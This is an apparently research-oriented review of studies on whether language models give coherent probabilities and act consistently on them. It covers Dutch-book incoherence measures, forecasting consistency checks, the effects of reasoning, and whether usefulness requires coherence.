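Simpler checks would miss most of these failures. Every model's probabilities for the states of $z$ summed to nearly 1, with a median error of 0.02 or less. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When tested in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. On a test of whether probability changes in a consistent direction with the size of a dose, 29% to 33% of their answers went the wrong way.

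### When the evidence is not in the prompt

Potash's prompts contain all the evidence, so every chat starts from the same information. Models seem to do worse when they have to rely on their own knowledge. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* divided populations into progressively smaller groups, asked frontier models for estimates about each group, combined them, and compared the result with the models' direct estimates for the whole population. Violations of the law of total probability were widespread. The combined estimates were often closer to data from real people than the direct ones, so the models apparently had knowledge about the groups that they failed to use when asked about the whole population.

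*From Prompts to Posteriors* also found frequent incoherence in forecasts of real events. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. For almost every combination of model and rule, the model's answers violated the rule in more than half the tests. Within a single chat, where the model had access to its earlier answers, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one test in 30 for the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B.

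These rates count any deviation as a violation, even the half-point gap typical of Claude Opus 5.5 in Potash's test, so we can't compare them directly with Potash's averages. The models were also different. Still, a five-point gap on a simple complement is larger than the average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol or Opus on much harder problems, and having the same evidence in every chat probably helps.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

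Potash found that larger residuals went with larger errors in all seven models. The rank correlation between residual size and the error in the direct answer ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Gemini, the average error was 0.41 in log-odds when the residual was at most 0.1 and 1.68 when it was above 0.5.

Part of this relation is arithmetic. If two answers to the same question disagree, they can't both be right, so

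$$|r|\;\le\;\text{error of the direct answer}+\text{error of the sum }D.$$

If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would be about 0.37 even with all items equally hard. This calculation isn't in the paper, and real errors won't fit its assumptions exactly, but it makes the observed correlations less surprising. Difficulty could explain the rest, since hard items are likely to produce both more contradictions and more errors.

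A residual can still be a useful warning because it can be computed without knowing the true probability, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Across all cases, the sum was closer less than half the time for every model, in contrast to the population estimates in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*.

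A model can also have a small residual and still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers missed the truth by 0.34 on average, about four times its mean residual. Its direct answers and its sums must often have been wrong by similar amounts in the same direction. Part of this error comes from verbal items, where the model may read "usually" as a different number than Potash intended. Its answers will still be coherent if it reads the word the same way in every chat.

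### More reasoning and any reasoning

The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, 400 to 500 per answer. DeepSeek used about 16,900 and ranked third in coherence. These models come from different companies with different training methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about how reasoning affects coherence.

Potash therefore also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning were not detectably more or less coherent. The correlations between reasoning length and the size of the residual ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and every 95% interval included zero. Some intervals extended beyond −0.2 or +0.2, so a modest effect is still possible.

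Reasoning length is also a poor measure of useful reasoning. A model may write more because it is stuck, which could hide any benefit of the extra reasoning. It may also keep writing after it has solved the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that had already calculated the correct probabilities often rechecked their arithmetic for thousands of tokens.

A better experiment would set the amount of reasoning deliberately. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, though they tested usefulness, not coherence. They asked nine reasoning models to estimate population statistics at low, medium and high effort. More effort didn't consistently improve accuracy or calibration. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. GPT-5.2 was an exception on accuracy. Its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high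 effort.

All seven of Potash's models reasoned before answering, so the study compares more reasoning with less and can't show what happens without any. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested its models both with and without reasoning. In one problem, the model had to identify an invented protein from a measurement, given the exact probability distributions. The correct probability of the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

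That problem tests accuracy, but a second experiment used the game twenty questions to test coherence more directly. It compared a model's beliefs about a hidden animal with the beliefs that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own probabilities for each answer. Reasoning greatly reduced the disagreement in all three models with optional reasoning, and Gemma-4-31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

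So reasoning can greatly improve coherence when the model is given the evidence, even if lengthening an already adequate chain of thought adds little. This counts against the broad claim that chain-of-thought does not restore coherence. The claim still holds for separate forecasts, where Gemini and Gemma each gave inconsistent answers even with reasoning.

### Which part of training?

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are nearly coherent on Potash's test. If Potash is right that neither was trained for coherence, then a model can do this well without such training. The companies haven't published enough about their methods to confirm Potash's claim about the training.

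Potash tested only finished models, so the results don't show whether the coherence came from pretraining, preference training, RLVR or something else. RLVR is a plausible contributor, because a model that learns to calculate correctly will give answers that are both accurate and coherent whenever the prompt contains all the numbers. Better calculation doesn't explain as easily why the two best models are also fairly coherent on verbal items, where they have to choose the numbers themselves.

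Potash released the items and code, and the whole run for GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4, so repeating the test on each training stage of Olmo 3 would be cheap. However, a model that small might handle the linked claims too poorly for its results to be good evidence about larger models.

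## Betting against model forecasts: how incoherent are they?

Potash tested one rule of probability. A bookmaker could test all the rules at once by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets against a model's forecasts that guarantees a profit. The size of that profit would measure how incoherent the forecasts are, but researchers began with simpler tests.

### A pull towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. The models gave separate probabilities for single events and for combinations such as "A and B". Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted these probabilities in ways that should always give zero, for example:

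$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, such as $Z_1$, averaged close to zero. Sums with one more plus term than minus terms, such as $Z_3$, were above zero, and sums with two more were higher still. People's judgements show the same pattern.

One explanation, called the Bayesian Sampler, is that people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and then hedge towards the middle, because a few cases are weak evidence. If $\theta$ is the underlying probability, $N$ the number of imagined cases and $\beta$ the strength of the hedge, the average answer is

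$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, every probability moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. Suppose a coherent forecaster starts with 0.4 for light rain, 0.3 for heavy rain and 0.7 for rain of either kind. These probabilities become 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, so the probabilities of the two kinds of rain sum to 0.76 instead of 0.66. But "rain" and "no rain" become 0.66 and 0.34, which still sum to 1.

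If this pull were the only distortion, a simple correction would remove it (here, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8). The evidence for it is limited, though. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results also fit a rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the imagined cases. Their argument that next-token training makes models behave like samplers is a conjecture. The larger models came closer to coherence, but none reached it.

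### Ten checks on forecasts of real events

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasts of real events. They took questions from prediction sites and news articles, had a language model write logically related versions, and asked for a probability for each version separately.

Paleka and colleagues also measure the size of each contradiction. They imagine a market in which prices move as people trade, because a bookmaker who never changed prices could lose an unlimited amount to anyone who spotted a contradiction. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $\log(p_1/p_0)$ if the statement is true and $\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ if it is false. The size of the contradiction is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

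For example, suppose a model gives a question 0.7 and a rewording of it 0.4. A trader who moves both prices to 0.555 earns 0.095 whatever happens. For a statement with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the score is 0.010, which is roughly where Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score 0.057 because a difference of a few percentage points counts for more when a probability is near 0 or 1.

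Most of the models answered both with and without a prompt to reason first, but Paleka and colleagues plotted the results together and did not compare the two conditions directly. Their detailed results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, can be set beside those for GPT-4o-mini, which answered without reasoning. These are the shares of tests that each model failed on the news questions:

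| Check | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events | 88% | 66% |
| Product rule, three events | 85% | 54% |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 75% | 63% |
| Negation | 43% | 52% |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 38% | 57% |
| Reworded question | 27% | 53% |
| Law of total probability | 27% | 45% |
| Limits on "P and Q" | 20% | 23% |
| Limits on "P or Q" | 13% | 48% |
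| Entailment | 10% | 18% |

o1-mini did better on the three checks that GPT-4o-mini failed most often and worse on the other seven. Its average violation was about twice as large, at 0.06 against 0.03. The models differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the gap to reasoning. But reasoning clearly didn't make o1-mini coherent, since it failed more than half of the rewording tests, which require no calculation with probabilities.

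### The largest guaranteed profit

Each of these checks covers only a few questions, so it can miss contradictions that involve more. Andrews and Sarkar search for every contradiction within a fixed set of questions about stock returns. They show a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and divide the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". The model gives a probability for each event in a separate chat.

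Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens when the return falls in range $j$, and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker again places a stake $b_i$ on each event, and the measure of incoherence is

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The inner part is the bookmaker's profit in the worst of the four outcomes, and the bookmaker chooses stakes to maximise it. We can write this as a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. We maximise the guaranteed profit $t$, subject to the profit being at least $t$ in each outcome and the stakes totalling at most 1.

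In one example, a model gave the two middle ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range, from −1 to 1, a probability of 0.8167. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each middle range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel out in every outcome, so the bookmaker keeps the difference of 0.0111.

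All three probabilities are multiples of 1/60 (24/60, 23/60 and 49/60), so the model probably counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range. Since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49, it seems to have miscounted in at least one chat. Andrews and Sarkar do not discuss this, but it may explain some of their other results.

The guaranteed profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast:

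$$\ell(p)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\Bigl|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j-p_i\Bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among the four ranges. The proof has three steps:

- The worst outcome for the bookmaker is as bad as the worst probability distribution over outcomes, because an average is never lower than its lowest member.
- A standard result, the minimax theorem, then allows us to fix the distribution first and let the bookmaker choose the stakes afterwards.
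- Against a fixed distribution, the best choice is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between the model's probability and the distribution's, so the profit equals that gap.

In the example, the nearest coherent forecast raises the probabilities of the two middle ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowers that of the combined range to 0.8056. A profit of 0.0111 therefore means that at least one probability must move by 1.11 percentage points to make the whole set coherent, and none has to move further.

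The same discrepancy gives a smaller profit when it is spread over more events. Here it is spread over three, so a discrepancy of 0.0334 gives a profit of a third of that, or about 0.0111. If the probabilities of "rain" and "dry" added up to 0.0334 more or less than 1, the profit would be half the discrepancy, or 0.0167. The measure also depends only on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are.

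### A hundredfold range

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) from the second half of 2025. The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that an adjustment of about a fifth of a percentage point was enough on average for GPT-OSS-120B, while Mistral Small needed about 20 points. A forecaster that ignored the questions and answered 0.5 to all 14 would score 0.25, not far above Mistral Small's average.

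The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that coherence varies more than accuracy, but the task partly guarantees this. Next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable, so even an excellent forecaster can't get a Brier score near zero, while perfect coherence is always possible. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each range a probability of a quarter would score exactly 0.2143 whatever the stock did, which is slightly better than the least accurate model.

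Still, the coherence measure is better at telling models apart. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, compared with 32 in Brier score.

General ability doesn't fully explain the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was more coherent than much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in reasoning may have contributed. Andrews and Sarkar left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting and asked it to reply with only a number, so a model that didn't reason by default had to answer immediately.

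### Small changes to the prompt

Even against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and of at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of any of these profits. Andrews and Sarkar used this model to study what makes forecasts more or less coherent.

Two of their changes drew the model's attention to the same information but had opposite effects. Listing how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit. Telling the model to count the returns itself, use the share in each range as a starting point and then apply its judgement raised the profit by a large amount. Miscounting is a likely reason, because the model had to count afresh in each of 14 chats and could make a mistake in any of them. The instruction to apply judgement may also have led to a different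 adjustment in each chat.

Information that might help a forecaster also reduced coherence. Naming the company slightly raised the profit from betting against the model, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a good deal. The model weighed the headline separately in each chat and may have given it a different weight each time.

Adding a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast increased the profit by up to about ten times. Most of the seven notes the researchers tried made the model significantly less coherent, including one about having had coffee that morning. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

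A small shift is enough to produce an effect of this size. Suppose the gut feeling pulls every probability a twentieth of the way towards 0.7. If the four ranges summed to 1 before, they now sum to 1.09. A bookmaker who sells the forecaster a quarter of a ticket on each range makes a guaranteed profit of 0.0225, about ten times the model's usual figure. A user who looked at any one of these forecasts would probably not notice the change.

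Questions that link events also made the forecasts less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added joint events, such as both falling by more than one standard deviation, the bookmaker's profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Part of this increase was automatic, because extra events can only give the bookmaker more opportunities. They therefore compared sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, the probabilities of some joint events had to add up to the probability of a single event. The profit was higher for these sets than for sets without that constraint, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days, so the constraint was itself a source of error.

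### Rare mistakes and averaging

When Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers did not change, so they conclude that randomness is not the main cause of its incoherence.

That conclusion may be too strong, because averaging does little against rare mistakes. Suppose a model is coherent in four runs and makes one counting mistake in the fifth, which lets a bettor make a profit of 0.010. The average profit over the five runs is 0.002. If we average the probabilities first, the mistake shrinks to a fifth of its size and the profit is again 0.002. Averaging the probabilities first helps only when mistakes in different runs are in opposite directions.

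The answers varied for about 70 of the 1,400 questions (14 for each of 100 stock-days). That is enough that occasional mistakes could have affected all 48 stock-days with a profit of at least 0.001, though they may not have. Taking the most common of the five answers to each question would be a better test, because it would remove most of the incoherence if rare mistakes caused it.

### All fourteen questions in one chat

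Asking all 14 questions together helped by far the most. The profit fell almost to zero, and what remained was about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement in the same chat also helped, but asking about two more loosely related events, such as overlapping ranges, made the model less coherent than asking one question at a time. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining questions whose answers constrain each other, not simply from asking more questions together.

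So GPT-OSS-120B can produce coherent probabilities for these events. Given the whole list, it can choose a probability for each of the four ranges and get the other ten answers by addition. If it is asked only about "between −1 and 1", it doesn't have to work out the two middle ranges separately, and it has no access to its separate answers about them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar improvement when related forecasts shared a chat.

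Chain-of-thought can improve the answer to a single question, but it can't check that answer against others that aren't in the model's context. To be coherent across separate chats, a model would have to reconstruct the same underlying distribution every time, whichever event the user asked about. Potash's best models come close to this when the prompt contains all the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B also came close on stock returns, but a headline or a stray remark changed its answers.

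Asking everything at once doesn't fully solve the problem in practice, because different users ask related questions at different times, and a company can't always know in advance which ones will matter. Two users can also get lists of answers that are each coherent but disagree, for example if only one of them mentions feeling optimistic.

### Are coherent models more accurate?

In the stock experiment, models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with calibration and coherence being independent, because the correlation describes which combinations are common across 15 models, not which are possible. A single forecaster can still be coherent and poorly calibrated, like the coherent dogmatist who is always wrong. The Brier score also depends on discrimination, so the correlation doesn't concern calibration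 alone.

Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. Moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set, by squared distance, always reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Mistral Small's probabilities were at least 0.199 from coherence on average, so incoherence must have added at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, to its Brier score, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the most and least accurate models.

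General ability probably explains another part. Paleka and colleagues compared about a dozen forecasters, and the correlation with accuracy depended heavily on the check:

| Measure compared with Brier score | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
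| Error rate on college-level MMLU questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined measure predicted forecasting accuracy only a little better than a general knowledge test did. With so few forecasters, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the forecasting company FutureSearch studied nine AI agents on 1,430 questions and found a rank correlation of 0.85, but it used a looser idea of consistency. A reviewing model looked for forecasts that didn't fit together and adjusted them, and the company measured how far the probabilities moved. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These probabilities are coherent, but the company considers them worth repairing because they imply that Austria is by far the most likely target. Recognizing that problem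 takes knowledge of the world, so the size of the adjustments may partly measure how wrong the forecasts were.

The adjusted forecasts had better Brier scores for all nine agents, and the improvement was significant for four, but the reviewer's knowledge could also explain this.

### Changing one and measuring the other

To test whether coherence improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent. They asked it each question and its negation, replaced the two answers with a consistent pair, and repeated the procedure on the results up to four times. On the news questions, the failure rate on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%. But the average violation over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

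The same procedure with reworded questions improved the Brier score to 0.175, and a version based on the law of total probability improved it to 0.173. Combining a question with its rewordings averages several forecasts of the same event, which often improves accuracy anyway. The negation result may have been worse because the model forecasts negated questions badly, so combining the answers adds new errors. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy overall.

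*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. The figures are changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 1 | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a consistent set of forecasts by projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
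| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Use a model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The first two methods removed every violation of the rules tested, but one slightly improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Both results are compatible with the squared-error guarantee, which applies to the total error across related questions, not to the error on the one a user cares about. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to an event and 0.5 to its complement, and the event happens. The nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. The total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18, but the error on the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.09.

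Averaging ten runs improved both properties. The gains were much larger than for GPT-OSS-120B, presumably because a forecaster that searches the web gives more varied answers. Platt scaling, the only method aimed purely at calibration, made the sums considerably less coherent.

The trained model was the most accurate, but coherence was probably not the main reason. The model also read the reasoning behind each forecast, and when Yuan and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

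## Confidence used for decisions: does it need to be coherent?

Making a model's forecasts coherent often improves their accuracy only slightly, if at all, but incoherence could still matter when someone acts on the forecasts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) act in line with the probabilities they state. The results below are for the models before the paper's extra training.

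### A student who may drop out

The test cases come from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. The model first uses only this description to estimate the probability that the student will drop out. In a new chat, it gets the same description plus a choice and its costs, and must give both a probability and a decision.

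Let $p$ be the probability of the event, $c_{FP}$ the cost of acting when the event would not have happened, and $c_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and not acting costs $p\,c_{FN}$. The two are equal at

$$p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}},$$

so the model should act whenever its probability is at least $p^*$. In the student's case, unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so $p^*=100/1{,}100$, or about 0.091. Even if the student had only a 20% chance of dropping out, offering support would cost 80 on average and doing nothing would cost 200.

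When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Random choices would contradict it half the time. The larger models contradicted their stated probabilities only slightly less often than the smaller ones.

Chain-of-thought prompting cut the rate of self-contradiction to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models (Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B). The smaller models still contradicted themselves on 15% to 50% of decisions when they reasoned first or had a worked example to follow. The chain-of-thought prompt also told the models to work out the expected value of each option and pick the better one, so part of the improvement may come from being told the right method.

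The models were also poor at recognising when they lacked the information to decide. In another test, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the cases and asked what, if anything, was missing. With direct prompts, the models were right on 11% to 43% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing.

### Beliefs that change with the stakes

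The cost of a mistake is no reason to change one's mind about how likely the event is. Yamin and colleagues therefore compared each model's probability before and after it saw the costs. Some of the difference is sampling noise, which they estimated by repeating the same prompts and then removed:

$$\text{excess shift}=\sqrt{(\text{average shift})^2-(\text{average shift from noise alone})^2}.$$

An average shift of 0.20 with a noise level of 0.12 gives an excess of 0.16. The models' excess shifts ranged from 0.16 to 0.24 with direct prompts and from 0.10 to 0.27 with chain-of-thought prompts or worked examples. The stated probabilities of Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B stayed fairly stable when the models reasoned first. Across all the models, reasoning made decisions fit the stated probabilities much better but did not reliably keep those probabilities stable.

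This instability also makes the low rate of contradictory decisions look better than it is. Suppose a model gives a different student a 5% chance of dropping out, then raises this to 15% after seeing the costs and offers support. The decision fits the new probability, so it doesn't count as an error. But at the original 5%, support would cost 95 on average and doing nothing would cost 50.

The result resembles Matta and colleagues' claim, because reasoning improved the use of the probabilities more than their consistency. However, Yamin and colleagues did not compare the probabilities with actual outcomes, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning improved calibration or discrimination.

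Some of the shifts may also be reasonable. In one version of the task, the model can buy insurance for 100 that pays 1,100 if the event happens. An insurer that sells at this price presumably expects to pay out less than 9.1% of the time, and a coherent forecaster could treat that as evidence about how likely the event is. The same applies to versions with a bookmaker or a trading desk, but not to those where the model is told only how much worse one mistake is than the other. Comparing the shifts between these two kinds of version would show whether the models were responding to the prices or just to the stakes.

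### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked for each model's probability, then showed it the market's probability in a separate prompt and told it to bet part of $100. If a model's probability $q$ is above the market's probability $m$, it should bet on "yes". A bettor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth should stake the fraction

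$$\frac{q-m}{1-m}$$

of it. With $q=0.554$ and $m=0.454$, the right bet is $18.30.

Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Seeing the market price might reasonably move a model's probability closer to the market's, but that alone would shrink the bet rather than reverse it.

Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin at unfair odds. A model that mistakenly bets on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one could still pass this check, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. If such a model gave an event a 30% chance and the market gave it 20%, the model would bet "no", although the right bet is "yes".

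The direction of a model's bets hardly changed when Pal and colleagues gave it a different goal. The bets may therefore have reflected a stable estimate, but one that differed from what the model had reported earlier. Yamin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for the probability and the action in one response.

Pal and colleagues also report that better-calibrated models sometimes bet less in line with their beliefs. Rank correlations between calibration and consistent betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the estimator and the betting goal. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these results don't establish a relationship.

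More capable models connect their beliefs and actions much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 responses.

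For the most capable models it could, with scores of 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised version of AUROC. Asking one of the best models for its probability once gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

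The contradictions that Yamin et al. and Pal et al. found may therefore occur mostly in small or older models. But Smolin and Wilder asked about only one event per case, so a model could do well on their test and still give incoherent probabilities to related events.

### Reasoning and consistent preferences

Decision theory also has coherence rules for preferences. The standard axioms of expected utility are:

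- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't reverse the preference.

Choices that satisfy all four can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

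Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, turned each axiom into a set of choices. For continuity, they offered models either a guaranteed $20 or a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble only once. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering followed the axioms more often than models that didn't.

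This is good evidence that reasoning can make choices more consistent, but some of the tests were mainly arithmetic. The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the models could calculate a correct answer. For example, the gamble is better than the certain $20 when the chance of $30 is above 50%. In the tests of the other two axioms, the model often had to choose its own goal.

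Reasoning didn't always determine the choice either. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, its written reasoning ended with the conclusion that it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not receive money, but its final answer was $30.

The probabilities in these gambles were also given, so the axiom tests don't show whether a model's own probabilities are coherent. Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that they are. Models could win a prize by drawing a red ball, and chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most of the models nearly always chose the urn with the known mixture.

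That choice is coherent if the model thinks the unknown urn probably has fewer red balls. But the prompt gave no reason to expect more black balls than red, so the model would presumably also avoid the unknown urn if black won the prize instead. Its choices would then imply a probability below 50% for red and below 50% for black, although one of the two must be drawn.

Preferences are also less consistent when money isn't the goal. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. A single ranking of moral principles could explain the choices in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking.

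There is a little evidence that post-training can make preferences less consistent. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices between gambles, and only the chat and instruct versions violated transitivity. There were few violations, and these versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF itself.

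### The argument that usefulness requires coherence

Matta and colleagues argue that confidence can't be reliably useful unless it is coherent. Their argument has two premises:

1. Some decisions depend on interpreting confidence as probability. Their examples are declining to answer when confidence is too low, passing a question to another model, and combining several uncertain answers.
2. Incoherent confidence has no consistent interpretation as probability.

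They conclude that incoherent confidence can't be relied on for such decisions. An incoherent estimator may have a low calibration error, but in their view its numbers match accuracy only on average, and by coincidence, and mean nothing in an individual case.

The second premise is true of a whole set of confidences because, by de Finetti's theorem, an incoherent set fits no probability distribution. But any single number between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself. So whether a contradiction matters depends on which numbers a decision uses, and that differs among the examples in the first premise.

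**Declining to answer** only requires confidence to be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 22 of 100 questions right. It has high confidence in 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and low confidence in the other 70, of which 4 are right. The AUROC is about 0.83. If a company accepts only the high-confidence answers, 60% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 22% if it accepts them all.

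This company would accept the same 30 answers whether "high" and "low" were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Yet with the second pair, the confidences in rival answers to one question would sum to far more than 1. A system that passes low-confidence questions to a stronger model would likewise pass on the same questions with either pair.

If we accept the measurements of Matta and colleagues, their study is a counterexample to their conclusion. Their agreement-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.825, which is good enough to be useful for selecting answers, despite an entailment violation rate of 31%. Incoherence caused by sensitivity to wording can still be a problem, because the system might answer one user's question and decline the same question worded differently by another user.

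**Choosing under known costs** also needs calibration. Suppose a college offers support to every student whose stated risk of dropping out is at least 0.091. If the risks are calibrated, this rule gives the lowest average cost the college can achieve using the stated risk alone. If students with a stated risk of 0.15 actually dropped out only 5% of the time, the college would waste money supporting them, even if the model ranked all students perfectly.

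Confidence doesn't need to be coherent to be useful for decisions. The ten-day weather forecasts in the earlier example were calibrated, although "rain" and "dry" were both at 0.6 on some days. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever "rain" is at 0.6 makes the wrong choice on four of the ten days, as does someone who leaves it at home whenever "dry" is at 0.6. Both do better than someone who always or never takes an umbrella, who is wrong on five days. The two forecasts lead to opposite decisions on day 1, but this doesn't matter to someone who uses only one of them.

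Incoherence does direct damage when software **combines probabilities**. Suppose exactly one of three parts in a machine is broken, and repairing it would cost $1,000 whichever part it is. In separate chats, a model gives the parts probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 of being broken. Software that multiplies each probability by the repair cost and adds the results gets an expected cost of $1,300, although the repair will cost exactly $1,000. If the software then accepts a replacement for $1,200, the company is certain to lose $200, even with no bookmaker exploiting the incoherence.

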